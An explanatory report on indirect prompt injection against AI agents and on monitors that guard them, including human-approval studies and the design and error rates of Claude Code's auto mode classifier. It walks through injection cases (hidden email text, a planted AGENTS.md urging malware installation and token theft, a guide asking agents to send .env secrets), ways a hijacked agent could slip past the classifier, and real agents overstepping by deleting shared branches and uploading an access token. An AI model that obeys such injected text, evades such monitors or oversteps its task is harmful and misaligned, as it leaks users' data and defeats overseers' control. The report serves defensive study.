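# AI monitors against prompt injection in large numbers of AI agents

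## Prompt injection and the kinds of AI monitor

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Sometimes the attacker types this text directly into the system. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants it in material that the model will read while working for someone else. Google (2025) gives emails, documents and calendar invites as typical examples.

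The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when a hijacked model could usually do little more than write the wrong thing. Companies have since connected models to mailboxes, code and payment systems, and some now run more of these agents than their staff can watch, so they use other models to watch them. An AI monitor is any model that watches another model at work and warns, blocks or reports. How much protection monitors give across hundreds or thousands of agents depends first on how the attack works and where a monitor can intervene.

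### From an email to a tool call

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model only produces text. Ordinary software gives it a prompt, checks the output for a request to use a tool, carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. Each request, such as to open an email, run a command or send a file, is a tool call. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer, which may take a few tool calls or hundreds.

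In a hypothetical case, an office manager asks an email agent to list the morning's messages that need a reply. The software builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of the available tools, which open emails, search files and send mail. The model outputs a call to open the first email. The software opens it, appends its text to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt.

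The third email comes from a caterer whom nobody in the office knows. Under the signature is a line of white text on a white background, with an instruction for any AI assistant reading the email to forward the seating plan for the summer picnic to the caterer's address. The manager would never see that line, but the software passes it to the model with the rest of the email. If the attack works, the model next outputs a call to search for the seating plan, then a call to send it. The model then writes its list, and the manager reads a good summary that doesn't mention the picnic.

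The attacker needed only an email address to obtain the seating plan. Losing a seating plan does little harm, but the same steps would cause a data breach if they exposed a customer list.

### Why the weakness persists

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database engine can never execute the text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. He wrote the piece in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed that the old fix would carry over.

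His argument is based on how a model processes its prompt. The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. It computes each new token from all the earlier ones. The manager's request and the caterer's hidden line are both in this sequence, and no mechanism inside the model enforces a boundary between an order and quoted material.

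Developers can add such a boundary by wrapping outside content in tags, or by training the model to give priority to instructions over anything in the data that looks like one. David C accepts that these measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but he doubts that they can ever bring the odds to zero, because the underlying technology does not itself distinguish instructions from data. He would have designers start by using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and treat detection as an addition. Gavish (2026), writing in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* for the team that defends Google's own office assistant, likewise says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

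An AI monitor is usually a language model too. It takes in the caterer's email as one sequence of tokens, as the agent does.

### Where a monitor can stand

A monitor can stand at three points in the loop: before the agent reads, before it acts, or over the logs afterwards.

An input scanner checks material for injected instructions before the agent relies on it. In the example, it would receive the caterer's email, find the white-on-white line, and remove it or hold the message back. When this works, the agent never sees the injection. But the same words also appear in harmless places, such as a security newsletter that quotes an injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched web pages for 3,963 typical phrases and got 31,206 matches, of which 15,387 remained after manual checking. The rest were tutorials, code samples, news articles and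 similar material. Phrase lists also miss attacks, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly, which is why David C distrusts them. A scanner built on a language model can take into account context that a phrase list ignores, but it still has to judge a text before anyone knows what the agent will do with it.

An action reviewer allows or blocks a tool call before it runs. It would receive the request to send the seating plan to an outside address, and the caterer's wording would matter much less because the action itself looks wrong. But the same call is right if the manager asked for the plan to go to the caterer. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the user wanted, and it delays every action it checks. A person can also do this job until approval fatigue sets in and they start approving calls out of habit.

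Monitoring the logs comes too late to protect the seating plan, but the log holds the whole chain, from the email through the search to the outgoing message. Comparing logs from many agents could also show that the same caterer wrote to forty offices. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal one early. However, complete logs are hard to keep. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost more than is practical, and the data is spread across several companies that do not share it. They recommend that firms log selectively and watch the high-stakes agents most closely.

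An organisation can act at more than one position. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the email security company Barracuda recommends measures at all of them: stripping hidden text before the AI system receives it, requiring human approval for payments, and watching for repeated injection attempts.

### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor scans 1,000 harmless emails and 40 injected ones in a month. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags; if it flags 5 of the 1,000, the rate is 0.5%. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through; if it misses 6 of the 40, the rate is 15%. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are attacks.

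The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If the agent ignores 4 of the 6 emails that got through and forwards a file for the other 2, the attack success rate is 2 in 40, or 5%. Measured this way, the rate depends on both how many attacks the monitor misses and how many of those the agent resists. Two companies' published success rates are therefore not comparable if one company tested its agent alone and the other tested its agent behind a monitor.

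All of these figures are based on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Against a filter that stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries 300 wordings has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if each wording has an independent 1% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", concludes that a 99% filter is effectively worthless in security, since one successful theft is enough. That seems too harsh for a filter that also raises an alarm, because repeated failures can expose the attacker before an attempt succeeds, provided that a person or program is checking the alarms.

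### Agents that act

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's tools, and those have changed quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen, arguing that time is short, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. These figures, which need careful interpretation, come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that researches the risks of advanced AI.

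Stein collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human checkers agreed with 81% of the sorting. The 27% and the 65% are shares of monthly downloads. Only 36% of the tools that developers had published were action tools.

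The tools come in packages called servers. Stein had download counts for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and he counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. But an installation is not a tool call, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same work, even gives the starting point as 24% in a caption.

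Despite all this, the direction of the trend holds. Among tools from registered companies, action tools went from 21% to 71% of downloads. Total downloads grew far more, from about 80,000 to 14 million. The most important detail for prompt injection is that half of downloads by the end of the period were of general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or run any code. Of those downloads, 94% included the ability to act. An agent with such a tool can read strangers' text on the open web and act on it in the same session, which is the combination the picnic example requires.

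### Injections in the wild

Researchers had shown for years that these attacks work. In April 2026, Google's threat-intelligence researchers examined whether criminals use them. They searched for known phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people checked what was left. Most were pranks, search-engine promotion, or attempts to steer AI summaries or keep AI readers off a site. A few were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files. The researchers thought these were crude and unlikely to succeed, and they found no significant use of the theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

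The study's best-known result is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The figure measures injections present on pages, not attempts that reached an agent. The archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 of those injections tried to extract data. The most common template instructed the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Thousands more injections came from site owners who wanted to protect personal data or copyright, or to unmask bots. The researchers then tested the injections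 on 13 models that had to summarise the pages. Small models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. These attacks were clumsy and aimed at a summariser, and a skilled attacker targeting an agent with tools could do much better.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither team saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of the same templates across many sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases. But this is weak evidence of organised crime, because the most common template asks for random numbers. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini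 nascosti agli agenti AI* describes a newer scan of 217 million web responses by the research group Signals Corps. Nearly 8,000 sites addressed AI systems in technical headers, which browsers do not display. One site asked for the word "meow", and another, which belonged to a research project, told agents to download and run a program.

The reports since July 2026 are more worrying but less well measured. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) relays a finding by the security company Zscaler that some sites contain hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. In October Barracuda described a phishing email with a password-protected attachment aimed at the person and hidden instructions aimed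 at the assistant that summarises the inbox, but did not say how widespread the campaign was. Stein cites earlier cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

As of October 2026, most serious prompt injection attacks are still research demonstrations. Live cases are few but increasing, and the public learns of most of them from companies that sell protection. The low counts from the open web are only partly reassuring, because an attacker who wants a particular firm's files would email that firm's agents or leave a document where they will find it, and no public crawl would record the attempt.

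TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes one such case, which rests on the account of the security firm Forever Security. The firm said it found a planted AGENTS.md file, a type of file in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents, in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions to install malware and send out the user's session tokens, which can give access to accounts without a password. The firm said it stopped the attack before it did real damage, but could not establish how the file had got there. It reproduced the hijack on two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and advised users to leave approval gates switched on.

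## How well people catch dangerous agent actions

Approval gates help only if people notice dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a direct test of whether they do. The article announced that from August 2026 the company's coding agent would use auto mode by default on several of its plans. In this mode, a language model classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow each action.

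### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

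The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
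| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when the classifier and the person both allow it, together they stop 943 of the 1,053 commands. Adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, a gain of six commands that required 1,053 people to answer every prompt in their sessions.

The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some commands looked more ordinary than others to both. But the main problem is the testers' low catch rate overall, since even 16 extra catches would have brought the combined total to only 90.5%.

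Adding a second reviewer can also reduce protection, if that reviewer can overrule the first. If a person has the final decision on commands the classifier blocks, and judges them as these testers did, only the 137 that both blocked stay blocked. The catch rate is then 13.0%, slightly worse than the person alone. This figure is pessimistic, because people would probably look harder at a command that came with a warning.

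The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not say how many testers each rate is based on.

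Fatigue explains only part of the result. If all the testers had caught commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179, still less than a fifth of the classifier's total. Shorter sessions and more breaks would therefore not close the gap.

### Approval in daily use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of those. Anthropic gives better evidence by comparing permission prompts with plans, the outlines that Claude Code can present before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently read the plans. But a user can reject a safe plan because another approach seems better, so the 39% is weak evidence that people would spot a dangerous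 one.

Many users skip some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow Python or another interpreter, which can run almost any code.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these. According to the paper, users turn it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

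Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in Claude Code in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent while it was working rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent rather than simply stopped supervising it.

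That is plausible for the quality of the work but less so for security. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five leading reasons was a suspected attack. Anthropic also describes the move to automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

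Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The accounts had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

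This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had warned in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. People working on production databases, where errors would have done more damage, may therefore have stayed with manual approval. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they could misrepresent the overall risk if the pipeline flagged manual and automatic sessions at different rates. Anthropic does not report how often human graders agreed with the model.

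### Weak points in the experiment

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment to justify a change that lets customers run the agent for longer. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and points out that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

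A catch rate means little without a false-positive rate, since a reviewer who blocks everything catches every attack. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. In March it had measured a rate of 0.4% for the classifier on its own employees' tool calls, so the classifier doesn't block everything. The published figures don't show whether the testers were lenient with every prompt or good at recognizing harmless ones.

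The testers were also not working on their own code, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer with a live customer database would probably be more careful. The article's text calls the participants "professional testers", but a chart caption that Willison describes calls them "developers", so it is unclear how many would have recognised a dangerous shell command.

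Anthropic does not say who chose the commands or how many different ones there were. If the company chose them, it may have favoured the kinds of danger its classifier's rules already describe. If the study used only a few commands, the overlap between human and machine misses could depend heavily on one or two of them.

For prompt injection, the most important limitation is that the commands were *clearly* dangerous, while an attacker would try to make the command look routine. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command that fetches them is the attack, but it looks like ordinary setup. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it, and a person who saw only the command would have no better chance. Both catch rates would probably be lower against such attacks.

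None of these objections makes it likely that people beat the classifier at this task. The testers would have had to do more than six times better to close the gap of 75 percentage points. But the objections make 13.6% a poor estimate of how well a careful engineer would do on a system she knows and is responsible for.

### Other studies of people supervising agents

People did much better in an independent experiment with shorter sessions. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action blocked 59.6%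 of the seven overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

The 59.6% is an average across actions that participants judged very differently. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, perhaps because it seemed helpful, but approved a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Excluding the airport call, they blocked about two thirds of the actions.

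Yan's study probably made bad actions easier to catch because it had only 18 prompts, each prompt described the action in plain language with the recipient, data or amount, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Real users of coding agents see long runs of technical commands, very few of which are attacks. Neither Yan's simulation nor Anthropic's experiment had real consequences, so low stakes alone cannot explain the poor result in Anthropic's.

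A second group in the study better shows what happens when a model flags actions and a person decides. For these 44 people, a model automatically allowed 8 of the 18 actions and escalated the other 10, including all 7 unauthorised ones. The participants still approved 46.1% of the unauthorised actions. They did no better than the first group, despite seeing fewer prompts. The prompts looked the same in both groups, so a stronger warning might have changed the result.

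A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. The share of unauthorised actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked about every action, but they reported feeling as much in control.

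*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to prompt injection. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had hijacked. In one task, choosing a job candidate, one CV contained hidden instructions. Like the office manager in the picnic example, participants read the agent's finished work rather than approving individual actions. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

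Among people who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% reported noticing something unusual. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. The paper gives group sizes of about 100 each in one place and of 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the difference between 20% and 25% is weak evidence that the alert works better than the reminder.

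Technical expertise did not help. Under the general notice, 6.8% of the experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the other participants. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but that term is too strong for a difference based on about 5 experts and 11 other participants. They suggest that experts checked the quality of the agent's output and trusted the process that produced it.

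An early study of this decline over a session is *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), in which the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped within the first half hour. Unlike the dial, an approval prompt stops the work until the user answers, but answering can become automatic too. Most users will also see far less than one attack per session.

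People also tend to accept what an automated system proposes, which psychologists call automation bias. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that Anthropic researchers tested this on 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm advice programme. The researchers secretly instructed each agent to favour one of two reasonable methods, chosen at random, at each of four decisions. The analysts followed the agent in 86% of the decisions, where 50% would have meant no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it, compared with 6% when the agent agreed.

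Both methods were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* makes this point and describes an independent study in which Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro gave 3,132 people hard questions with deliberately false AI suggestions. Participants could always answer that they did not know. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. This weakens the argument that Anthropic's testers would have done well with something at stake, although a quiz penalty is much less serious than a deleted database.

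Together, the independent studies support the direction of Anthropic's result but not its exact size. People can judge a small number of clearly described actions fairly well, but they are poor at finding a rare attack among many routine requests, and even worse when they see only the agent's finished work.

### Fewer and better prompts

Most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Such a prompt can hide what the user needs to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a Python setup script. Approving the command authorises whatever code the script contains. Such uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports.

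Rewording the prompt will not always fix this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may be in an earlier step or a different file. It also summarises older research which found that few people attend to or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether the user could undo an action, which would at least help people decide which actions to check more carefully.

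People have less and less attention to give each agent action. Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, agents were working six hours by August for every hour a person worked. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything her agents produced. Turan, in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second nominally has more oversight, but it can be less safe, because every request uses up attention and pushes the reviewer towards approving without looking.

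Irreversible actions may be among the few that a person should still review. In its autonomy study, Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents and other software built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing only these actions would spare people more than 99 in 100 requests. However, a model would still have to sort the actions correctly, and people can wrongly approve an action that was correctly escalated, as Yan's participants did.

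Anthropic wrote in its March article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, after publishing the experiment, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment does not contradict this advice, because it did not test experienced engineers reviewing a few important changes to their own systems.

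### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union will legally require human oversight for some of these systems. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its capabilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

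Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not generally require a person to approve each action. A provider could plausibly comply by having a classifier check every tool call while a trained person watches for problems and can halt the agent. A provider that relied on approval prompts alone would have a weaker case for compliance, because it is hard to argue that the prompts enable people to detect anomalies if people block only 14% of clearly dangerous commands.

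The duty covers only high-risk systems. These would usually include an agent that screens job applicants, like the one in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but not an ordinary coding assistant. The EU had planned to apply most of these rules from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

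## Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier in place of the human approver

In the tester experiment, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026, and Willison (2026) described it that day in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as an alternative to the option that turns off all approval prompts.

Anthropic was more concerned about agents exceeding their instructions without any attacker's involvement, which it calls overeager behaviour, than about prompt injection. It keeps a log of such incidents among its own agents. One agent deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading a request, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. It argues that the same defence works against injected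 instructions, since the system can block a harmful action whatever led to it.

### From request to verdict

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the date format on a website for booking picnic tables. The project folder contains a set-up guide by an outside contributor, which includes an instruction for AI agents to send the project's .env file, which holds passwords and access keys, to a web address for "validation". Anthropic uses a similar example in its account.

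The agent first asks to open the guide. Auto mode sorts requests into three tiers. Reading a file belongs to the first, which covers tools that cannot change anything and commands the user has approved in advance. These run without a check by the classifier. But auto mode suspends the user's broadest approval rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

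An input scanner checks the guide's text before it reaches the agent. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the scanner adds a warning to treat it as suspect and follow the user's request. The scanner doesn't remove the text, so the agent still reads the attacker's instruction and may follow it.

Suppose the warning fails. The agent first edits the website's date code. The classifier doesn't check this edit because it falls in the second tier, which covers changes to files inside the project folder. The developer can review and undo those changes later with version control, the software that records each change to the code. The agent then requests a command that would send the .env file to the outside address. This request falls in the third tier, the only one that goes to the classifier, which also covers other shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools, changes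 outside the project folder and requests to launch more agents.

The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and it can run twice on the same action. In the first stage, its instructions are to lean towards blocking and to answer with a single token, yes or no. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the classifier runs again with the same prompt and a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the second. The second run also takes less computation because the system can reuse its earlier processing of nearly all of the prompt.

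The prompt contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, so the address in the guide counts as external. The prompt also instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect instead of the command's wording. For example, if an agent writes and runs a script, the classifier should evaluate what the script does.

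Finally, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action. The developer asked for a date fix, which doesn't authorise sending passwords to a stranger, so the classifier should block the command.

### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier can reach this verdict without the set-up guide, which Claude Code never gives it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the agent's prose and everything the tools return.

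Removing the tool results is the main protection against prompt injection at this point. Strangers' text enters the system through those results, so without them the line in the guide cannot reach the classifier directly. Removing the agent's prose prevents it from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an upload, or that the branch it was about to delete was its own, and a classifier that read this might treat it as true.

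An attacker can still reach the classifier indirectly, because a hijacked agent chooses the tool calls that the classifier judges. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent has a chance of getting past the classifier too, and it added the input scanner for this reason. A successful attack has to get past the scanner and also produce a tool call that looks safe and in line with the user's request.

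Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it do worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen design still loses information that can change a decision. If an agent cancels "job abc123" on a shared cluster and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or invented it. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a similar problem with code repositories. The classifier treats a repository as private unless its address or something else in the input suggests otherwise. The agent can run a command to check, but when Claude Code sends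 the classifier's requests itself, the classifier receives the command without the tool result. It could therefore allow the agent to publish confidential work in a public repository, although separate rules forbid putting passwords or personal data there.

A user's instruction can also be lost during a long session. If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any command that uploads code to the shared repository. But it rereads the instruction from the transcript at each check, and Claude Code condenses long transcripts to save space. If the condensed version omits the instruction, the classifier no longer has it. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation as of November 2026, recommends a fixed rule for any limit that has to hold.

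Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more context. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, so a project's rule against overwriting shared history guides both the agent and the classifier.

But CLAUDE.md often sits in the project folder, which may also contain a stranger's code. A planted copy, like the AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found, could influence both models. Anthropic guards against this risk for the classifier's own settings. Auto mode ignores any stored in the project folder, because a downloaded repository could otherwise grant itself permissions. Under the classifier's instructions, no permission can lift the ban on leaking data either. That should protect the .env file, but the ban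 is weaker than a fixed rule because a language model has to interpret it.

### Handing work to a subagent

Claude Code can start subagents and give each one part of a task. In a subagent's transcript, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If a hijacked main agent told a subagent to upload the .env file, the instruction would look like the user's to a classifier that checked only the subagent.

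Claude Code therefore runs the classifier on the assignment before the subagent starts. At that point the classifier still has the developer's original request, so it can detect that the upload came from the agent, not the developer, and block it. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the main agent's.

When the subagent finishes, the classifier runs again on the full history of the subagent's actions, because a subagent with a harmless assignment can read an injection while working. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a security warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent. The warning is then the main agent's only protection against material from a subagent that an attacker may control.

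Claude Code now also checks the messages that agents send each other, but its default rules allow messages between agents working together in the same session.

### The two-stage error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was harmless tool calls from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second was overeager actions that an employee had refused during a session or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was data thefts that Anthropic generated artificially, many of which it disguised.

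| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only what the first flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch an action the first stage missed. If all 10,000 employee calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them and the second released about 810, or 95%. The second stage also released 39 of the 982 thefts the first had flagged, or 4%, and about 11% of the flagged overeager actions. Its reasoning therefore separates theft from ordinary work quite well, but is less reliable when an agent has merely gone too far.

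For a developer, the second stage is probably worth adding, because it reduces false blocks from about one in every 12 calls to about one in 250. An organisation that worries mainly about stolen data might prefer the first stage alone, because adding the second more than triples the number of thefts that get through.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the least certain figure because it represents only about nine misses out of 52. Its standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, compared with about 4% to 7% for the synthetic thefts. The 6.6% for the first stage does not correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

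The true rate could also be higher than the interval suggests, because the 52 actions may have been easier to catch than most. Each was in the set because a person had noticed it. In the tester experiment, people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so the classifier may also miss the actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage, which usually makes a system perform better on its test set than on new cases.

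In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

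An attacker benefits from this weakness only if the injected action resembles something the user requested. The picnic site's developer said nothing that could be mistaken for consent to upload passwords, which may partly explain why the classifier missed far fewer thefts than overeager actions. If the developer had asked the agent to send the set-up files to a contractor, an injection that changed the address would be harder to catch.

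The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. The user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite, so telling the agent "you can force-push" does not lift the block. An approval normally covers only one action. These instructions address the error directly, but Anthropic's August article reports no repeat of the test on overeager actions, so their effect is unclear.

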